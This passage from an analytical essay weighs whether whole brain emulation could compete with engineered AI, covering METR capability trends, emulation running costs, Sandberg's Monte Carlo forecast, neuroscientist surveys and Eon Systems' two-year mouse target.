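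His remark that a technology which doesn't work has no applications helps explain why emulation gets less funding than AI. A mediocre language model is already useful, so a company can sell it and spend the money on a better one, whereas half an emulation does nothing useful. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, by djbinder, estimates spending specifically on emulation in the low tens of millions of dollars a year, and spending on AI research and development at $100–200 billion.

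### Engineered AI in November 2026

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures progress by "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks with checkable answers, and on coding and optimisation they usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

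Models do worse when a task depends on judgement. METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But the newest models, such as Opus 5.5, have gone from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" at designing tests within a year.

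The exact task lengths are uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for errors in the human times. The doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent in every version, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were consistently too long or too short. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared projections from METR's results with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time, the projected lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

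This is a good reason not to assume that an AI with a 27-hour horizon can replace an employee for three days. It doesn't change which technology came first, because nobody has an emulation that can do one minute of such work. Engineered AI came first in programming and in much other intellectual work with checkable results, so the priority claim holds for that work.

The priority claim is still unsettled for the kinds of judgement that models lack. An emulation would have to acquire that judgement before engineered systems do to disprove the claim there, and those systems are already improving at it. Hanson's economic case for emulation is weaker, because it depended on AI being so hard to build that human-level work would still need a human brain.

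### Are neural networks already copies of the brain?

This conclusion assumes that language models are engineered. Someone might object that copying has already succeeded, because language models run on artificial neural networks, which take their name and basic idea from the brain.

A unit in such a network takes numbers x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>2</sub> and so on from other units, multiplies each by a weight, and computes

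y = f(w<sub>1</sub>x<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>x<sub>2</sub> + … + b)

where b is a constant and f a simple fixed function. This resembles a neuron adding up its inputs, but nobody measured the weights in a brain. Training sets them, usually by a method called backpropagation, which works out how much each weight contributed to an error and adjusts it accordingly.

djbinder sorted twenty major advances in the field by how much they owed to neuroscience. Only two had a strong debt: the idea of a neural network in 1958, and convolutional networks, which process images, in 1989. Five had a weak connection. The other thirteen had none, including backpropagation and the transformer, the design behind modern language models. Even convolutional networks reuse the same weights at every position in an image, which real neurons have no plausible way of doing.

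In one of the weak cases, AI researchers had the idea before anyone found it in a brain. Temporal-difference learning, in which a program learns from the gap between one prediction and the next, came from mathematics and the psychology of behaviour. Nearly a decade later, neuroscientists found that dopamine neurons seem to signal such a gap.

One person sorted the twenty advances, so the classification is imprecise, and a neuroscientist might move several of them. But a language model would not be a part-by-part copy under any version of the list, so neural networks are a case of inspiration. If they were counted as copies, brain emulation could not be the first exception, since it would be at least the second.

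### Would brain research help AI first?

Brain research could still contribute more to engineered AI than it has so far. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* raises the worry that it would do so long before anyone finished an emulation. On this view, a completed emulation might be very good for humanity, but solving anywhere from 5 to 95 per cent of the problems would mostly speed up AI, because getting some of the brain's abilities into software is much easier than getting all of them.

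If a laboratory discovered the rule by which cortical neurons strengthen their connections, an AI company could try it in a network the following week. An emulation team would still have to scan a brain, correct the resulting map and measure hundreds of other types of cell. If this is typical, each advance towards emulation also helps engineered AI, its main competitor, which can use the advance sooner.

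The argument applies better to some kinds of research than others. A LessWrong reader who mostly agreed with it replied that the answer depends on what a project does, and that mapping the connections of whole brains was probably beneficial. A map doesn't reveal the learning rule, so it would be less immediately useful to an AI company.

djbinder tried to estimate the size of the effect for an extra $100 million spent on emulation. If neuroscience accounts for 3 per cent of progress in AI, and the money equals 7 per cent of a year's relevant neuroscience, AI would arrive earlier by

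0.03 × 0.07 × 365 ≈ 0.8 days

The 3 per cent figure is a judgement based on past advances. If current methods stopped working and the missing idea was in the brain, neuroscience would matter much more. djbinder allows for this by supposing a 20 per cent chance per decade of a discovery that saves five years. This raises the share from 3 to 10 per cent and the answer to between two and three days.

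A small effect will disappoint anyone who hoped that brain research would improve AI, but it also makes the spillover a weak reason to stop that research. Whatever its size, the spillover doesn't support the claim that emulation would come first, because engineers are ahead without the knowledge and can be the first to use any of it that helps.

### The price of an hour's thought

djbinder argues that emulations are unlikely ever to compete with purpose-built AI for intellectual work. The argument starts with memory. A model that includes long-term learning, and leaves out the weakest synapses, needs about two petabytes, which takes roughly 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 processors. At $2 an hour each, the bill is

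20,000 × $2 = $40,000 an hour

Nobody has tested whether a detailed brain model still works without its weakest synapses. If it needs them all, the cost doubles.

The emulation could think at most about five times faster than a person. The model advances in steps of a tenth of a millisecond of brain time, and every processor has to finish a step before any of them can begin the next. At five times normal speed, each step has to finish in 20 microseconds. The calculations for the neurons take about 11 microseconds, which leaves about 9 for the processors to exchange signals. At ten times normal speed, each step would have to finish in 10 microseconds, which is less time than the calculations alone take.

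An hour of thought would therefore cost between $8,000 and $40,000, or 40 to 200 times as much as a senior professional at $200 an hour. A language model can write a 2,000-word memo with about 3,000 tokens (the word fragments in which AI companies measure output), at a cost of less than ten cents. An emulation that spent three hours on the same memo could cost $120,000. In real work, an AI system often has to plan, check and redo things, but even if it used a thousand times as many tokens, the memo would cost less than $100.

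The supply of hardware also limits the number of copies. djbinder estimates that the world's AI processors will be equivalent to 40 million H100s by the end of 2026, enough to run 2,000 emulations if they did nothing else. The most favourable case in the table above requires 7,700 emulations.

Cheaper computing could make emulations competitive with human workers, which was Hanson's original comparison, but it wouldn't help them much against the AI systems that have appeared since. The figure of $40,000 an hour uses today's prices, and a human emulation is probably decades away. If the cost of computing halved every two years, an hour would cost $200 in about fifteen years, possibly before anyone could build an emulation. But AI systems use the same processors, so they would get cheaper too.

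Another reply is that programmers might reduce the computing needed by training a smaller network to imitate the emulation, a process called distillation. In 2020 the researcher Joseph Carlsmith estimated that the brain's mental work requires around 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, about one six-hundredth of what djbinder's central case requires. If the cost fell in proportion, an hour would cost about $67. But the smaller network would be a simulation rather than an emulation. And djbinder thinks that although distillation might capture a person's next few seconds fairly cheaply, capturing how their beliefs change over years could mean running the full emulation for years to produce the training data.

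djbinder gives a more general reason to expect a cheap emulation to lose. Evolution had to build brains from what cells and chemistry allow, and much of a brain's activity has nothing to do with abstract thought. A faithful copy inherits all of this, whereas an engineer can leave it out. The brain does have the advantage of running on about 20 watts, but an emulation on ordinary processors loses it. At 700 watts each, 20,000 H100s would use 14 megawatts. Chips designed to work more like neurons might recover some of the difference, though nobody has shown that they could run a whole human brain.

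Current AI's weakness on tasks that need judgement doesn't justify the cost of emulation either, because the cheapest substitute on those tasks is a living expert at $200 an hour. The exception is an ability so rare that an employer can't hire more of it at any price. If only one person understood a problem, a hundred copies of that person might be worth a great deal, although they might all get stuck in the same place because they would have the same ideas.

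Some people want emulations because they think copies of carefully chosen people could be trusted to supervise advanced AI or do dangerous research in its place. djbinder replies that living people with AI tools would be much cheaper, and that small errors in the simulated chemistry might produce someone who is "effectively drunk or insane". djbinder also thinks developers can examine and test an AI system more thoroughly than a copied person. The point about testing is less convincing, since researchers still struggle to explain what large networks have learned, but it would be rash to assume that a decent person would still behave well when run as a hundred copies in a data centre.

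If governments banned more advanced AI everywhere, a person would again be the cheapest alternative to an emulation for some work, and Hanson's case would partly hold again. djbinder gives about a 1 per cent chance that the world both keeps to such a ban and finds emulations useful under it.

### Preserving one person

A person who hopes to survive as an emulation can't use a language model instead, though relatives who want comfort might accept one. When there is no adequate substitute, an emulation is worth making only if it costs less than someone would pay for it. A person who thinks the copy would be somebody else might pay nothing.

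The economics also lose their best feature. Hanson's lawyer needed one scan for any number of copies, but preserving a thousand people requires a thousand scans. If m people share the cost of development, the condition for each of them is

D/m + S + r < v

djbinder expects most of the differences between people to be in their wiring, so researchers might need to work out the rules for human neurons only once. With a million customers, $30 billion of development would come to $30,000 each. The scan would not get cheaper in the same way. Current projections put even later human brain maps in the tens of billions of dollars, and running an emulation continuously for a year at $40,000 an hour would cost another $350 million.

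Unlike employers, who need the work now, customers for preservation can wait. A preserved brain could be stored until scanning was cheap, and the finished scan could be stored until computing was cheap. Storing two petabytes would cost $40,000 a month at an ordinary cloud price of $20 per terabyte a month. The condition could therefore be met eventually, if somebody keeps paying for storage and the tissue still contains what the scan needs.

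An emulation meant to preserve a person must also be more accurate than one meant to do a job, because the person's family would probably mind differences that an employer might not. djbinder expects an emulation with slightly wrong learning rules to resemble someone who has taken a strong drug for a long time, recognisable but with different emotions and a different way of learning.

### Testing treatments and studying the brain

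For testing drugs, the substitutes are animals, cells in a dish and human volunteers. An emulation would offer something that none of these can. Researchers could start two identical copies, give the drug to one and compare them, so that any difference beyond the model's random noise would be due to the drug. In an ordinary trial, people's differences hide the effect. The number of patients needed in each group is roughly

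16 × (σ/d)<sup>2</sup>

where σ measures how much patients vary and d is the size of the effect. If the effect is half as large as the usual variation, each group needs 64 people.

Identical copies avoid this problem only for the person whose brain was scanned. A drug that helps one brain may harm another, so researchers would still need to scan and emulate many people. At the running costs above, simulating an eight-week course of treatment would cost between $11 million and $54 million per copy, far more than a volunteer would. The emulation would also have to include whatever the drug acts on, which may require more chemical detail and therefore more computing. If an emulation can suffer, a dangerous experiment on it is hard to justify even when the experiment is cheap.

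Emulation looks much more worthwhile for smaller brains. If the running cost falls in proportion to neuron count, a mouse emulation would cost about $33 an hour and a fly emulation about eight cents. A live mouse is still cheaper to keep, but researchers cannot record every neuron in it. In an emulation, they could read any value at any moment, undo a change and try again. Schons considers this the unique advantage of emulation because it combines the realism of a nervous system with the convenience of a computer model, but accepts that scientists have other ways to study disease and consciousness.

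Schons also quotes the physicist Richard Feynman's line "What I cannot create, I do not understand". Being able to create something doesn't mean you understand it, as the work on the copied 6502 processor showed, so a mouse emulation would not by itself explain how the mouse's brain works. But researchers could run far more experiments on it than on living mice, and check the most surprising results on a few real ones. Shiu and colleagues already did this on a small scale with their fly model and the salt-sensing neurons.

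A copy therefore seems most likely to satisfy the cost condition in research, where laboratories everywhere can share one scan of a fly or a mouse and the running costs are low. Success there would be only a minor exception to the cost claim, though, because people who want to know how a fly's brain works have little use for a machine that works differently. Drug testing is a fairer comparison, because a company checking whether a treatment is safe doesn't care whether the answer comes from a copied brain or an AI system trained on patients' records.

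## What does the rule imply for forecasts of when emulation arrives?

Most forecasters concentrate on when emulation will become possible. They estimate when each of the three preconditions (scanning, translating and running) will be met and take the latest date. The historical rule has little to do with most of these estimates. It bears mainly on whether emulation will ever arrive, which the best-known forecast leaves out.

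### A forecast made from three dates

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, used a computer to generate 100,000 possible futures and counted how often emulation had arrived by each year. Anders Sandberg had co-written the 2008 roadmap and took the computing requirements from it. For each future, the program goes through six steps:

1. It picks a level of detail at random, centred roughly on level 5 (electrophysiology). This fixes the computing power C that an emulation needs.
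2. It picks a budget B between $1 million and $1 billion.
3. It draws a curve M(t) for the computing power that a dollar buys in year t, by fitting an S-shaped curve to a random sample of historical data. Computing is ready in the first year when M(t) × B reaches C.
4. It picks a year within the next 30 when serious work on scanning whole brains begins.
5. It adds a delay of around ten years for scanning, and a separate delay for neuroscience with a much wider spread.
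6. It takes the latest of the three dates.

In symbols, the arrival date is

T = max(T<sub>computing</sub>, T<sub>scanning</sub>, T<sub>neuroscience</sub>)

Emulation has to wait for the last of its three preconditions, so it tends to arrive later than the date for any one of them suggests. Suppose each precondition has an even chance of being ready by 2050. If the three are independent, the chance that all of them are ready by then is only 12.5 per cent. For emulation to have an even chance by 2050, each would need a chance of about 79 per cent. Sandberg's dates are not fully independent, because scanning and neuroscience share a starting year, but they still combine in this way.

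In the runs where emulation arrived, half of the arrivals came before 2064, and the middle half fell between 2053 and 2080. Only 2.4 per cent came before 2040. Computing was the last obstacle in 56 per cent of runs, neuroscience in 35 per cent and scanning in 8 per cent.

These figures record what one well-informed person thought in 2014. Sandberg describes the model as little more than a combination of his own guesses, and the results depend heavily on the computing curve. An older set of data on computer prices gave a median of 2059 and made neuroscience the most common last obstacle. Steady exponential growth, with no ceiling, gave a median of 2115. Removing the ceiling delays emulation by half a century because the exponential curve follows the slow long-term trend and misses the faster progress after 2000.

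Alstott (2014) says in *Will We Hit a Wall?* that most forecasters consider only some of the technologies that emulation needs. Emulation has to wait for the slowest of these, so leaving out a technology can make a forecast too early but never too late. Sandberg's model has no separate date for staining a whole brain evenly or for measuring how each type of synapse learns. It also ignores the cost of energy, although some of its emulations would use more electricity than the world produced at the time.

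### "If it ever arrives"

Sandberg's median gives emulation a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2064 "if it ever arrives". The forecast assumes that scientists can eventually turn a scan into a working model, and Sandberg thinks nobody can estimate the chance that this assumption is wrong. The median also excludes the 20 per cent of simulation runs in which computers never became good enough.

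Later writers often drop the condition, which turns a claim about timing into a claim about likelihood. *Everything and More* says Sandberg is 50 per cent confident that emulation will arrive by 2064. *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?*, an online explainer, gives 2064 as Sandberg's median for when the technology will first be available.

The two are related by

P(by year t) = P(ever) × P(by year t, if ever)

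If emulation has a 30 per cent chance of ever arriving, its chance of arriving by 2064 is 0.3 × 0.5, or 15 per cent. The table applies Sandberg's dates to other starting probabilities.

| Chance that emulation ever arrives | By 2053 | By 2064 | By 2080 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.5% | 5% | 7.5% |
| 30% | 7.5% | 15% | 22.5% |
| 60% | 15% | 30% | 45% |
| 90% | 22.5% | 45% | 67.5% |

The first two rows have no year by which emulation is more likely than not to have arrived, so a forecaster with those views would have no median date to report. The chance that emulation ever arrives should also fall as time passes without success. Someone who starts at 30 per cent and sees no emulation by 2064 should lower that chance to 0.15 ÷ 0.85, or about 18 per cent.

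Comparing medians alone can be badly misleading, even between two versions of the same model, because the medians cover only the runs that succeed. In the main version, 80 per cent of runs succeed and their median is 2064, so the chance of emulation by then is 40 per cent. The version with the older price data has a median five years earlier but is more pessimistic. Only 49 per cent of its runs succeed, and the chance of emulation is still only 37 per cent by 2074.

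The historical rule matters most for P(ever), which itself has two parts:

P(ever) = P(possible) × P(someone pays for it, if possible)

The 30 per cent in the example could come from a 60 per cent chance that emulation is possible and a 50 per cent chance that, if it is, somebody pays for it. The cost claim lowers the second probability. The priority claim also lowers it, indirectly, because buyers who already have engineered AI have less reason to fund a copy.

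The forecast also depends on whether people must know why a brain works before they can copy it. If they must, the neuroscience date in Sandberg's model becomes the date when they have a theory of the brain, and the delay the model allows may be far too short.

The rule-of-succession odds are the odds that the next case will be an exception to the rule, not P(ever), the probability that emulation ever arrives. Emulation could arrive without being an exception. For example, an emulation that appeared in 2090 but was expensive and had little practical use would be consistent with both the priority and cost claims.

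### What other forecasters were asked

Eth, Foust and Whale (2014), in *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century*, considered whether emulation would exist by 2063, using scenarios instead of random draws. They built four scenarios from the two questions they considered most uncertain: whether engineers could build tiny probes to collect data inside living brains, and whether the culture around emulation would be cooperative or competitive. They judged the most likely scenario to be one in which emulation exists and people use it for moderately cooperative ends. But the most likely of four scenarios may have a probability not much above 25 per cent, so this is a weaker prediction than it sounds. Recording from living brains has also turned out to be one of the slower technologies to develop.

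The largest survey is by Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, in *What are memories made of?*. Between August and October 2024 they collected answers from 312 neuroscientists, of whom 33 had published on the physical basis of memory and 279 had presented work at a computational neuroscience conference. They defined an emulation as a digital brain whose responses would be indistinguishable from the original's. They then asked for the years by which respondents were 10, 50 and 90 per cent confident that one would have existed for at least one worm, mouse and human. These were the median answers:

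| Species | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

Respondents could answer "Never", so their dates allow for the possibility that emulation doesn't arrive. Sandberg's 2064 assumes that it does, so it isn't directly comparable with their 2125. But that assumption doesn't explain the whole gap. Sandberg's curve reaches roughly 67 per cent by 2075, and it would fall to the neuroscientists' 10 per cent only if emulation had a 15 per cent chance of ever arriving. The median respondent was 90 per cent confident of a human emulation by 2200, and only about one in ten gave it less than a 10 per cent chance of ever being achievable. Neuroscientists therefore seem to think emulation is possible but will take a long time.

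One reason to treat these answers cautiously is that only 12 per cent of the memory researchers and 7 per cent of the conference group replied, though the invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, which should have limited how many replied out of enthusiasm for emulation. The answer choices were also coarse, with no option between 2095 and 2125. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked people to disregard moral and social consequences, so the answers are better evidence about what is possible than about what anyone will choose to build.

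A smaller survey, reported in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, asked only about possibility. Of the 46 people invited, 22 replied between April and June 2025. On average, they gave a 62 per cent probability that emulation would *ever* be technically able to revive someone preserved in 2025 or earlier. Fourteen of the 22 expected emulation to be the first method of revival to become available.

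This is an estimate of something close to P(possible), with no date attached. The organisers told respondents to assume that the preserved people had stayed in storage and that technology had advanced far enough, and to ignore whether revival was desirable. The question was harder than Sandberg's in one respect, because emulation would fail if today's preservation methods lose too much information. But most respondents work in the field, and the organisers recruited them through a conference and their own professional networks, so they were likely to be optimistic.

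Schons gives some of the earliest dates for a human emulation. The first step is to emulate a brain of under a million neurons, such as a fly's, which might take three to eight years. If that succeeds, Schons expects a mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. Schons allows for the human date slipping by 20 to 50 years, possibly to the end of the century. Schons also expects the first emulations to be generic brains without any one person's memories.

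According to Tech Brew (2019), Randal Koene said he would be "astonished" by even a simple mouse upload within 20 years, and equally astonished if nobody had emulated a human brain within a century.

### What cheaper computers and faster maps change

Sandberg's model capped the budget for computing at $1 billion. AI companies have since built clusters that cost several times as much, and *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) identifies experimental data as the main barrier, "not hardware or algorithms". If Sandberg repeated the exercise today, computing power would probably be the last requirement met in fewer of the runs.

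Bigger budgets have less effect than one might expect, because computing gets cheaper anyway. If its price halves every two years, a budget ten times larger makes the necessary computing affordable less than seven years sooner. A tenfold increase is plenty if a spiking network is detailed enough. But if an emulation has to track the concentrations of small molecules, the gap is a factor of millions, and computing could still be the last requirement to be met.

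Faster mapping would hardly change Sandberg's result. Scanning was the last obstacle in only 8 per cent of runs, so even free and instant scanning would leave the date unchanged in the other 92 per cent. Faster mapping could help more by speeding up neuroscience, an effect that Sandberg suggests a better model would include. Cheap maps of many small animals, for example, might help researchers work out how a cell's structure determines its behaviour.

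Progress since 2014 has therefore made the forecast depend more on neuroscience, which is the hardest part to predict. Forecasters would normally look at how long similar projects took, but Sandberg points out that researchers won't know which projects are similar until they know what kind of problem they are solving. That will be too late to help the forecast. Attempts to calculate odds from the history of copying have the same difficulty.

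### Would AI bring emulation forward?

AI already traces neurons and corrects brain maps, and it increasingly does research. A capable enough AI could design experiments, find the rules that turn a scan into a model, and write faster simulation software. That would help most with neuroscience, where the delay is longest and least certain.

Suppose that without such AI, emulation would arrive in 2064, and that AI able to do most research appears in 2034, when 30 years of work remain. If AI can do 20 of those years' work 20 times faster, while the other ten years of slow experiments take as long as before, the remaining time is

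20/20 + 10 = 11 years

and emulation arrives in 2045. Even much better AI could hardly finish the work in less than a year, because neurons grown in a dish take a month or more to mature and a careful team would scan and test at least one mouse before destroying a human brain. Schons also doubts that AI can quickly replace the practical skill that laboratory workers build up over years.

But engineered AI could also delay emulation, because it has already removed most of the commercial reason to fund emulation. An AI able to speed up neuroscience would be an even better substitute for an emulated worker. Researchers and investors may leave the field years before AI can make up for their absence.

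Both effects fit into the same formula. If emulation has a 30 per cent chance of ever arriving, and a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2064 if it does, the chance of emulation by 2064 is 15 per cent. If AI raises the 50 per cent to 80 and leaves the 30 per cent unchanged, the chance of emulation by 2064 rises to 24 per cent. If the loss of demand also halves the 30 per cent, the chance is 12 per cent, lower than without AI. The two effects cancel when AI lowers the chance that emulation ever arrives to about 19 per cent.

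The first effect is probably stronger in the long run. If AI made emulation much cheaper, buyers wouldn't need to be willing to pay as much, and researchers and people who hope to survive as software would still be interested. Eon Systems' home page, *Brain emulation so humans can flourish in a world with superintelligence*, even uses AI as a selling point, presenting emulation as a way for people to do well alongside far more capable machines. Over the next decade, though, the loss of money and talent may matter more.

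None of this makes it likely that emulation will overtake engineered AI. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, report that forecasts of artificial general intelligence have moved much earlier. By early 2026, prediction markets and models based on computing trends had central estimates in the 2030s. A large survey of AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task. That median is close to Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation and nearly 80 years before the neuroscientists' median.

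Sarma and colleagues recommend asking forecasters conditional questions, which would be particularly useful here. A forecaster could give one date for emulation if AI can do most scientific research by 2035, and another if it can't. A single median combines the two, so readers can't tell how much of the optimism depends on AI.

### Eon's two-year target for a mouse

In March 2026 The Decoder reported that Eon Systems, the company behind the "fly upload", planned to emulate a mouse brain within two years. Its recruitment page, *Join Us in Mapping the Future of Intelligence*, gives the same goal. The company intends to map every connection with expansion microscopy and combine the map with tens of thousands of hours of brain activity recordings.

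The map alone would probably take longer than that. Under Schons's optimistic plan, mapping a mouse brain would take about five years. The McGovern Institute at MIT reports that mapping the much smaller fly brain took six years and that researchers expect to need another 10 to 15 for the mouse.

A mouse brain is about 500 cubic millimetres. At the published speed of the expansion method LICONN, one microscope would take about 370 years to image it, so Eon would need about 370 microscopes to finish in one year, or fewer with faster optics. Even with PATHFINDER, proofreading would take more than 3,500 person-years.

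Eon would then have to turn the map into a working model, which nobody has managed for a worm or a fly. The recordings would help, but they would miss most of the mouse's neurons, which lie too deep to image with a microscope. The neuroscientists in the 2024 survey put the chance of a mouse emulation by 2045 at 10 per cent.

Eon is therefore very unlikely to meet its target if "emulation" keeps its usual meaning. It could still release an impressive model by early 2028, because computers can already run a mouse-sized network of simple neurons, and modellers can guess the missing wiring, as the Fudan team did. Such a model would need the same comparisons with randomly wired networks as the virtual flies. A missed deadline would be only weak evidence against emulation in the longer term, because hardly anyone else expected success so soon. A real mouse emulation by 2028 would be a good reason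 to move every date in this section decades earlier.

### How much warning would there be?

The last obstacle to be overcome affects both when emulation arrives and how much warning people get. If that obstacle is computing power, researchers will already know how to scan and model brains, and they will emulate small animals first because those need less computing. A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse's. If computing needs grow in proportion and the price of computing halves every two years, a project that can only just afford to emulate a mouse brain would need about ten halvings, or 20 years, before it could afford a human one. A budget 100 times larger would cut the wait to about seven years, which is still enough time for governments to notice and respond.

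If the breakthrough in neuroscience comes late, emulation could arrive with far less warning. Computers would already be fast enough, and Sandberg warns that the public might have stopped paying attention after decades without visible progress. Worm emulation already fits this description. If somebody then found the missing rules, going from a failed worm emulation to a working human one might require only a human scan.

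There could also be many emulations from the start. When computing came last in Sandberg's model, $1 million bought at most one emulation on the day the technology arrived. When scanning or neuroscience came last, $1 million often bought up to a thousand, and in a sizeable minority of runs it bought billions. Sandberg is unsure how seriously to take the largest numbers, which come from runs where brains turn out to be unexpectedly simple and computers have improved for decades before emulation arrives.

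At today's costs, scanning a human brain would give others warning, because a project that took years, thousands of microscopes and tens of billions of dollars would be hard to hide. There would be no such warning if people had already scanned human brains for medical research or preservation and stored the results. A laboratory that discovered the missing rules could then try them on a stored scan almost immediately.
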